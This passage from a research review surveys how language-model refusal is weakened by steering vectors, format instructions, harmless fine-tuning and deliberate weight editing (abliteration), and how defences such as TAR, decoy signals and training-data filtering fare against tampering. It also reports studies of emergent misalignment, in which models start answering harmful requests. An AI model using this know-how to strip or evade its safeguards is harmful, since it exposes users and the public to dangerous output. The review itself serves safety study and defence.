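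This calculation can mislead when a model starts out answering almost no harmful requests, because steering then has little room to lower attack success. On plain requests, Llama's figures were −0.3 and +24.4, and steering may have strengthened refusal more than the −0.3 shows. But a lack of room can't explain a rise of 23.6 points. The averages could also combine traits that have opposite effects, but this seems less likely because steering towards each of the three traits reduced Llama's false refusals on borderline harmless prompts.

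Llama-3.1-8B is also the model in which Korznikov and colleagues tested their features, so the choice of model may explain part of the disagreement over overlap. It can't explain all of it, since random vectors had almost as much effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

Steering strength probably matters too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses random vectors as a control on Qwen3-1.7B, which often declines questions about events after its training data ends. None of the three random vectors had an effect when scaled to be shorter than the activation, but one partly suppressed refusals when scaled to be longer. Steering against the refusal direction cut refusals from 100% to 40% with a vector only about a third as long as the activation.

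At that strength, the direction of the push clearly mattered more than its size. But these were refusals for lack of knowledge, and the researcher applied each push only once, just before the answer began, while Korznikov and colleagues pushed throughout. A test of three random vectors on 30 questions could also easily miss an effect of a few percent.

### A few sensitive directions

Models may also be much more sensitive to steering in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured this using second derivatives, which describe how sharply the probability of a chosen first word curves as the steering vector changes. The paper calls the most sensitive directions "sharp". The component along these directions made up only 1% to 5% of the squared length of ordinary steering vectors.

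That small part seems to weaken refusal a lot. Vectors meant to strengthen refusal weakened it in two of three models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 78% to 36–44% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 24–52% in Llama-3.1-8B. With the sharp part removed, refusal rates were 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama.

Overlap with the usual refusal direction doesn't easily explain the effect. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.20 with that direction, so they pointed slightly towards refusal and should have increased refusals. But Azizi and colleagues computed each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, so these may have been poor refusal vectors. They also identified refusals mainly by keywords, which can miss some.

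Steering along the sharp directions doesn't reliably produce harmful answers either. When the researchers steered against refusal using only the sharp part, Qwen fully complied with just 2% of harmful requests and gave incoherent partial answers to another 40%, while Llama refused every request. Evidently, a strong disturbance can make an answer incoherent without making it harmful. This may be why random vectors, which have no consistent effect on refusal, produce harmful answers only a few percent of the time.

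### How far the findings agree

The two main studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they tested different conditions. Korznikov and colleagues used only plain requests, while Li and colleagues also used jailbreaks, which bring requests closer to the threshold for refusal. The trait vectors that Li and colleagues used changed attack success most with jailbreaks. On plain requests, they changed it by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model, which is about as much as the random vectors did, although the steering strengths aren't directly comparable.

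Unlike features for modal verbs or brand identity, traits such as self-awareness and sycophancy also concern how an assistant behaves, which safety training shapes, so some overlap with refusal is unsurprising. Some of the nine trait vectors had clearly positive cosines with refusal and others had clearly negative ones, whereas the listed features all had cosines within about 0.02 of zero. With so little variation among the features, a correlation between cosine and harm would be very hard to detect even if overlap mattered.

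Overlap with the refusal mechanism therefore probably explains much of the large effect that trait vectors have under jailbreaks, at least in the Qwen models. The usual refusal direction captures only a minority of that overlap. Strong pushes also seem to add a risk of a few percent by disturbing the model, and apparently a much larger one in some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B. The JSON vector produced harmful answers 20% of the time in the similar Llama-3-8B, far more often than random vectors did in Llama-3.1-8B. It therefore probably did more than disturb the model, though the requests, strengths and judges differed.

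The clinic that wants its model to discuss overdoses has good reason to reject a helpfulness vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is clearly negative, but a cosine near zero isn't enough reason to trust one.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would vary the overlap and the rest of the vector separately. Researchers could make four versions of each vector, all of the same length:

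| | Original remainder | Random remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap kept | The original vector | Only the overlap is meaningful |
| Overlap removed | Only the remainder is meaningful | A random control |

If overlap with the usual refusal direction explains the damage, the two versions that keep the overlap should do equal harm, and the two without it should do little. If only the strength of the push matters, all four should do about the same harm. If the versions with the original remainder do more harm whether or not they keep the overlap, the remainder must contain something else that weakens refusal. Researchers could then also remove the other known refusal directions and see whether the extra harm disappears.

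Testing whether overlap with refusal explains the effect would need hundreds of vectors of different kinds, applied at several strengths and in both directions, with the same model, requests and judge throughout. The requests should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests. If a model already refuses every harmful request, any change in how often it refuses them can only make it less safe, whether the vector disturbs the model or pushes against refusal. Harmless requests could help distinguish these explanations, because disturbance might make the model refuse some of them, while a push against refusal should make it refuse fewer.

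Later layers could recreate the overlap after the researchers remove it. To check, they could hold the activation's position along the refusal direction at its unsteered value in every later layer. If the model still gave as many harmful answers, the vector would have to be weakening refusal in some other way.

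## Loss of refusal through instructions and fine-tuning

Models can stop refusing harmful requests even without a steering vector. An ordinary formatting instruction can make a model answer a harmful question it would otherwise refuse, and further training on harmless examples can weaken its refusals until someone restores them. The side effects of steering are therefore part of a wider problem. These side effects don't show that models have a general direction for obedience, because a model may also stop refusing when following an instruction takes priority over refusing.

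### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a model gives each possible opening of its answer a raw score, and the probability of an opening is proportional to e raised to that score. For one harmful question, refusing and answering both score 2, so the model refuses half the time. A user then adds a rule to reply with a single letter, and the letter scores 5. The probability of refusal falls to

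e² / (e² + e² + e⁵) ≈ 0.05

The score for refusing is still 2. The model's training to refuse conflicts here with its training to follow instructions, and following the instruction has the higher score.

Alternatively, refusing and following instructions might share an internal direction, so that an instruction pushes the model away from refusal. If the score for refusing falls from 2 to −1 and the score for answering stays at 2, the probability of refusal is

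e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e²) ≈ 0.05

A conflict between goals and a shared direction would produce the same drop in refusals. To distinguish them, researchers have to examine what happens to the refusal signal inside the model.

### Neutral instructions

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request can make models of several types and sizes refuse less often. In Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers compared the subspaces spanned by differences in average activations related to refusal, harm and instructions. The subspaces contained partly overlapping information about harm and instructions, so a shared direction could account for part of the effect.

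Their steering results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. A vector computed from prompts without instructions failed to bring refusals back when the prompt contained neutral instructions. If the instructions had only moved the activation backwards along that vector, a strong enough push forwards should have cancelled it. Vectors related to instructions but not to refusal did bring refusals back, perhaps by weakening the influence of the instructions. That fits a conflict between goals, but the researchers also found signs that neutral instructions change the geometry of refusal, so the first vector may have failed because refusal now lay in a somewhat different direction.

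Some safeguards work by adding a refusal vector. A clinic's prompts will usually include instructions about length, tone and format, and a vector computed from requests without such instructions may not work on them.

### Answering with a letter

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied a particularly strict format rule. They compared WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with a version they made by removing the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice questions but refused some of the open-ended ones, Llama much more often than Qwen.

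The instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the change. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the refusal measure was about 0.5 when the prompt contained just the question and its options. It was 0.34 to 0.52 when the prompt also said that the question was multiple-choice. Adding the letter-only instruction cut it to about 0.05 in all three wordings tested.

This measure is the probability that Llama's answer begins with "I", which was the first word of 99.5% of its open-ended refusals. A letter rule should lower that probability even if the refusal signal stays intact, as in the first calculation above. The internal measurements are more informative. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and just under 0.04 in the multiple-choice version,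 compared with about 0.03 for harmless questions. A conflict alone could explain this only if the activation became about three times as long without moving along the refusal direction. It is more likely that the refusal signal never fully forms.

The researchers also disabled the attention heads that contribute most to choosing a letter. This raised the refusal measure from about 0.008 to 0.05, while disabling randomly chosen heads hardly changed it. Choosing a letter evidently suppresses refusal in Llama, but something else must too, because most of the missing refusal did not return. In Qwen3-8B, the letter rule had a similar effect on behaviour, but the internal evidence was weak because the similarities were all close to zero and disabling the heads did not restore refusal.

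The JSON vector may weaken refusals in a similar way.

### What multiple-choice safety tests measure

Multiple-choice tests are popular in safety evaluations because a computer can grade them without a judge model. Epifantsev and colleagues found that, on these tests, the models were about as accurate on questions they would refuse in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. A WMDP score therefore measures what a model knows and reveals very little about whether it will refuse to share that knowledge.

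The test can also miss damage to a model's safeguards. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama's activations, the model's probabilities for the correct letters hardly changed, but it became less likely to refuse the open-ended questions. If a company adapts an open-weight model and the model's WMDP score stays the same, its hazardous knowledge is probably unchanged, but it could have stopped refusing altogether.

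The researchers recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice scores. They cite earlier work in which switching between the two formats changed safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points on identical items. Developers comparing two models, or one model before and after a change, should at least use the same format.

### Whether examples of helpfulness add up

If models had a general readiness to comply, examples of an assistant complying should strengthen it, whatever the request. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this by placing example exchanges before a harmful request. The assistant helped with a harmless request in some examples and a harmful one in others.

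The first experiment varied the share of harmful examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed. If models learned only that "the assistant complies", this share should have no effect. It had an effect in all four models, although a small one in GPT-OSS-20B. This rules out only the strictest version of that explanation, in which harmless and harmful examples count equally.

A second test asked whether harmless examples count at all. Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples fixed, added harmless ones, and fitted

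log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(harmless examples + 1)

Harmless examples made harmful answers less likely in two of the four models, whereas a general increase in willingness to comply would have produced a positive β₂. In Gemma 4 31B, β₂ was −0.20, so adding 31 harmless examples multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 32^(−0.20), or about one half. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Only GPT-OSS-20B had a positive value, 0.03, which would raise the odds by about 12% for the same number of examples.

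OLMo's developers also publish versions of the model from earlier in its training. In the version that had only learned to imitate good answers, β₂ was 0.09, and 31 harmless examples would raise the odds of harmful compliance by about 37%. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect disappeared. The strength of the link between helpfulness and harmful compliance thus seems to depend on how developers train the model, though this evidence comes from only one model. Dai and Patel also didn't examine its activations, so the link could have been either a shared direction or a conflict that later training resolved.

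### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary helpful data weakened safeguards even when the user did not intend this. They also broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten examples, none explicitly harmful, that presented it as completely obedient. According to Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, these examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones.

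The model's new self-image may not fully explain the obedience result, because the examples also taught the model other habits. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a link between obedience and harm than it first appears. The result for ordinary data is more relevant to the clinic, and later research has confirmed it but also narrowed its scope.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions and answers. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows attack success rates on direct harmful requests.

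| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 harmless examples did no measurable harm. Updating all the weights severely weakened the models' safety, but it also damaged them in other ways. Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Few companies would knowingly deploy a model with that much damage, so Qwen is a better example of a hidden safety failure. Its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70% after 100 examples.

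A common explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusal is that some examples happen to push the weights in directions that undo safety training. This conflict made the damage worse in tests on Llama but wasn't necessary for it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training by one measure, attacks still succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

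Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found much less damage when they trained models as a practitioner might (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They used LoRA and, for tasks with checkable answers, chose the version of each model that did best on the task. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of safety questions before training and to 3.6–7.8% afterwards, depending on the task. Safety tended to worsen early in training and then recover, for reasons they don't yet understand.

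They also found problems with measuring safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B appeared to give harmful answers 48.7% of the time, up from 27.0%. But the model had learned to answer safety questions with single letters too, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Results varied with the test used, and training Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems made it look safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

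Guo and colleagues' figure of 44.8% for Llama with LoRA still conflicts with these results. The two groups used different training settings, test questions and judges, any of which could explain the gap. Until someone varies these one at a time, the safest conclusion is that harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals but often doesn't, and that a company can't predict the outcome from its training data alone.

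The type of training also affects how harmful a model becomes. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to maths and coding problems. Fine-tuning on example answers consistently made models more harmful, while reinforcement learning improved their maths and coding but left harmfulness essentially unchanged. The researchers attribute this to rewards that have little to do with unsafe text, combined with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

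### What fine-tuned models still recognise

Harmless fine-tuning seems to leave a model's recognition of harm largely intact. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a compliance direction from harmful requests paired with either a harmful answer or a refusal. The two directions were almost at right angles in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's activations on harmful requests shifted considerably along the compliance direction but only slightly along the harm direction. Harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart.

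The compliance direction also helped identify which training examples to avoid. Examples that pushed the model furthest along it weakened refusals the most, and training on those that pushed it least preserved refusals better. This is the closest link between the steering and fine-tuning results, because a direction in the activations helped predict how training would change the weights. But the direction is derived entirely from responses to harmful requests, so it is close to a reversed refusal direction. Its usefulness doesn't show that refusal shares a direction with following instructions in general.

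Guo and colleagues likewise found that the refusal signal in their fine-tuned Llama still grew through the later layers, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. This resembles the first calculation, in which the score for refusal stays the same but the score for complying exceeds it. They also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the one from before fine-tuning, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the damage is in the last layers. However, the final-layer activation determines the model's next word, so replacing it would restore the original preference wherever the damage had occurred.

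The ease of repair is more convincing evidence that these models still recognise harm, because a model that no longer did would probably need more help. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. Even without retraining, starting the answer with an apology lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The researchers checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reading, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal, so a clinic that repairs its model this way should also test it on harmless questions.

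The same pattern appears in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of up to 87.12% after training on the most damaging selections of harmless recordings. The models still detected harm but stopped refusing.

### False medical requests

Models can also cause harm when the user means no harm and the model knows enough to see the problem. Chen, Gao and colleagues (*When Helpfulness Backfires*, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) gave five models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. For example, a user might say that Tylenol has new side effects and ask for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Acetaminophen is the active ingredient in Tylenol, so the note would be illogical and dangerous. The models could match the names, but some wrote such notes every time.

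Here helpfulness conflicts with accuracy. Nothing in the request sounds harmful, so the refusal direction may not be involved, and a filter for dangerous requests would probably miss the request too.

Models rejected more illogical requests when the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. Fine-tuning on such requests also helped, without noticeably lowering scores on general tests. A clinic that tunes its model to be more accommodating should therefore test it on requests with false premises as well as malicious ones.

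### Steering and fine-tuning compared

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the misbehaviour produced by steering and by fine-tuning, which is hard to compare across separate studies. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns bad behaviour in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, and then behaves badly in unrelated areas. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations, and added that average to the original models as a steering vector. The table shows the share of harmful requests on one test that received a harmful and coherent answer.

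| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than fine-tuning, but this depends on how strongly they steered. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the vector at its original length produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time, far less than fine-tuning did. The rate peaked at 37.4% when the vector was lengthened, then fell to zero at greater lengths as the output became incoherent. The table therefore compares ordinary fine-tuning with an amplified version of part of its effect.

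The harmful answers also differed in content. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often added unrequested code, scoring 40 out of 100 on a measure of irrelevant code, compared with 11 for the steered model. Averaging the change across many prompts may keep the shared part of the change and lose much of the detail about code. The steered model also sometimes answered requests that the fine-tuned model refused. The scores for Llama and Gemma mean little, because fine-tuning produced only about two and six harmful answers respectively.

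Both routes led to harmful compliance in many areas, but the experiment provides less evidence about emergent misalignment than its title suggests. Cao and colleagues note that earlier researchers distinguished emergent misalignment from a jailbreak because a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions. Cao and colleagues mainly tested direct harmful requests, so their figures largely measure lost refusals.

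Vectors derived from fine-tuning on secure code, used as a control, did not weaken refusal to a degree comparable with the insecure-code vectors. Both kinds of fine-tuning teach a model to do the coding task it receives, so if readiness to do as asked weakened refusal, both vectors should have weakened it. The kind of code the model learned to write apparently mattered more than its compliance.

There is better evidence that removing refusals on one topic affects related topics. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), models trained to stop refusing requests about a single concept also behaved worse on other concepts, especially those they represented similarly to it in their earlier layers. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas to the training data largely prevented this. If the clinic trains its model to answer questions about overdoses, it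 should look for lost refusals first in related subjects, such as poisons.

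## Removing refusal by editing weights

Steering and fine-tuning often weaken refusal as a side effect, but people can also remove it deliberately and permanently by editing a model's weights. The weights determine what each layer adds to the activations, so someone who wants to make the same change to every activation can sometimes build it into the weights. The edited model runs like any other, without steering software, and every copy of it includes the change.

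### What the edit does and costs

Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing the refusal direction while a model runs is mathematically equivalent to a permanent edit to its weights. They tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows attack success rates with and without the developer's default system prompt, which precedes the user's message.

| Model | Original, with instructions | Edited, with instructions | Edited, without instructions |
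|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default instructions contain explicit safety guidelines, and the edited models still gave few harmful answers when those instructions were included. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out, so the last column better shows what publishing the weights makes possible.

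The edit did very little harm to the models' abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, general knowledge scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points and school maths scores by −0.7 to +1.5. TruthfulQA was the only test on which all five scored lower, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a careful answer can resemble a refusal, so some loss is unsurprising. Editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing.

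These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later safety training could have made refusal harder to remove. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases and found that abliteration, a common name for such edits, had not become uniformly harder. The result depended on the models, the method and the budget.

### What a compliance direction adds for an attacker

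Anyone who can add a compliance vector to a model's activations almost certainly has its weights, and can therefore remove its refusals outright. By this argument, publishing a compliance direction gives a determined attacker very little. Arditi and colleagues made a similar argument about their own method, saying that it "marginally lowers the bar" but doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

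The results on effectiveness support the argument well. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B on 16% of direct requests, while the edited model gave them on 22.6% or 79.9%, depending on the instructions it was given. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections from the same test, but an attacker would have little reason to prefer the vector.

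Steering a model takes some technical skill, whereas people can download a model that someone else has edited. Thousands of modified models are already available. An attacker who steers a model instead of editing it saves a few dollars at most.

Another reason for an attacker to edit weights instead of steering is that strong steering can make answers incoherent, while the edited models kept nearly all their measured abilities. But standard tests may miss some changes. Young cites Fafuła's finding that removing refusal made models' decisions more optimistic on a task that had never triggered refusals.

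Steering may be harder to detect than weight editing. Casper and colleagues describe methods for tracing models, including watermarks in the weights and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Some can reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. An investigator who had traced an edited copy to its original could compare the two and find the change. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the same comparison would find nothing. This matters only when someone inspects the model, which nobody does when an attacker runs it at home. To catch steering, a hosting company would have to test how its customers' models answer.

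The argument is weaker when researchers apply it to one method after another. Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with fine-tuning, and the next researcher can compare a new method with their edit. Even if each method only slightly reduces the skill an attacker needs, the total reduction can be large.

### The people the argument leaves out

The larger problem is that the person who misuses the model may not be the one who applied the compliance direction. Someone who can only use the clinic's model through its website can't edit the weights, but can still misuse the model more easily if the clinic's steering has weakened its refusals.

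Suppose 100 people want harmful answers. Ten can run a model themselves and would remove its refusals anyway, so the vector makes no difference to them. The other 90 have access only to the clinic's chatbot, and each tries one jailbreak. If steering raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, they get 63 harmful answers instead of 36. Some of the 90 might have found an unrestricted model elsewhere, which would reduce the added harm but not eliminate it.

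The right comparison for the steered model is the model the clinic would otherwise have used, not an edited one, because it would not have removed refusals on purpose. By that standard, the effects of steering on jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé III measured and the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data both increase risk.

Keeping compliance directions secret would therefore do little to stop capable attackers, but warning deployers and giving them good tests would help prevent accidental harm.

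### Refusal and capability

A model that no longer refuses still knows only what it knew before. For a dangerous technical question, the chance that it gives a correct answer is

P(correct answer) = P(it answers) × P(it is correct, if it answers)

Suppose a model answers 5% of such questions and 60% of its answers are correct, so it answers 3% of all the questions correctly. Removing refusal might raise the share it answers to 95%, and the share it answers correctly to 57%. If the model had never learned the subject and only 10% of its answers were correct, it would answer just 9.5% of the questions correctly even after refusal was removed.

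Young summarises an experiment by David and Gervais in which removing refusal raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites Carleo and colleagues, who found that edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software but that the models' size limited their success. An attack success rate mostly reflects willingness, so it can rise sharply while the model becomes barely more capable.

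Tampering can raise a model's harm score while making the model less dangerous, because it can also make the model less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to get the highest possible harm score, and the model's accuracy on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy on that test.

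Removing refusal doesn't add to a model's knowledge, but that is less reassuring for harms that need no special knowledge. Any competent model can write a threatening message or a defamatory article, so refusal may be the only thing that stops it. Even on technical subjects, a capable model may know far more than the person asking, so removing refusal can greatly increase what that person can find out.

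### Spreading refusal through the model

If refusal depends on a small part of the model, one defence is to make it depend on a larger part. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes training that temporarily disables the neurons most responsible for refusal and rewards the model for refusing without them. As other neurons begin to contribute to refusal, the training disables those too, which spreads refusal across more neurons.

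Another approach is to train models to give longer refusals, so that the refusal signal extends over many tokens. According to Young's summary, Abu Shairah and colleagues found that editing these models reduced their refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

Training doesn't always spread refusal as intended. Young cites work by Lan and colleagues in which safety training against attacks moved one model's refusal signal without making it more complex, so an attacker who searched again would presumably find it.

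A third defence plants a decoy signal, so that an attacker who tries to remove refusal removes the decoy instead. Young reports that this cut one attack's success from 88.7% to 18%, but *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that success rose back to 65% when the attacker adapted to the decoy.

*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will remove refusal, and trains the model to give false answers to hazardous requests when they do. This may protect against someone who can't check the answers. But if the clinic's staff had weakened refusals by accident, the model might give a nurse false information about an overdose. That could be worse than a refusal, which at least makes it obvious that the model hasn't helped.

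### Training against later tampering

Other developers try to make safeguards survive further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known method, TAR. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard. They then repeatedly simulate a fine-tuning attack, measure how badly the safeguard fails, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In simplified form, the training minimises

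a × S(weights after a simulated attack) + b × R(current weights)

S is high when the attack defeats the safeguard, and R is high when the model gets worse at ordinary text. The numbers a and b set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, where a step is one update to the weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and a lower score means a stronger safeguard. RMU is an earlier method for making a model unlearn a subject.

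| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

The attacks restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but very little of the knowledge that TAR had suppressed. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points, and it was weaker against some attacks that differed from those used in its training.

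TAR did much less to preserve refusal than to suppress knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, the average success rate of jailbreaks was 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% for the TAR model, though the paper elsewhere reports 61.7% for TAR. The TAR model also scored lower on conversation, at 6.3 compared with 8.1 for the original. TAR's reputation therefore comes mainly from its results on suppressing knowledge.

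### What independent tests found

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might not deter many people, because that much fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They searched for the most damaging version of each attack and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack while keeping most of its abilities. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93, so larger models did not appear to be more resistant.

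Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had released with extra defences. The TAR version lowered the worst score by 0.12. But its accuracy on the knowledge and reasoning test was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that gap came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. TAR lowered the average harm score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet average harm scores stayed at 0.70 or higher.

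One of their experiments suggests that developers may get much better results because they test their defences against weaker attacks. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the tuned defences in the experiment offered almost no protection, and all of them left a score of at least 0.82.

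Defences against fine-tuning may also fail against other changes to a model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that attacks without fine-tuning succeeded against defended models 16% to 96% of the time.

The defences may still be useful to honest deployers. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, one of them, CRL, barely helped against malicious fine-tuning, but after harmless fine-tuning it lowered the average harm score from 0.35 to 0.26. A clinic that adapts its model in good faith might therefore benefit from CRL, even though an attacker could easily defeat it.

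### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Defences that protect refusal leave the model's knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites the view that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. If so, preventing the model from learning the dangerous material would be a more durable safeguard.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms common in texts about biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. A less strict version used a small classifier on part of the data to keep documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

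On questions without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject.

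The clinic could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally restoring the missing knowledge. But it should first check whether the filter removed anything the clinic needs. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap with the filtered material.

Ten thousand steps is not much for a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute, since creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker needs.

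Other evidence favours filtering over unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, in models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a subject took 13 times as much training text after the strongest filtering as after unlearning. Filtering's advantage grew with model size. However, under both approaches, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, so results from small models may overstate how much retraining filtering would withstand in a large one. *DETER* (2026) explores suppressing a subject while the model is still learning, so that adding it later takes more work.

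### Where filtering fails

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and having the abstract in the prompt.

The danger is limited because a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. Casper and colleagues note that experts search better than novices, so a model that knows a subject may search better than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

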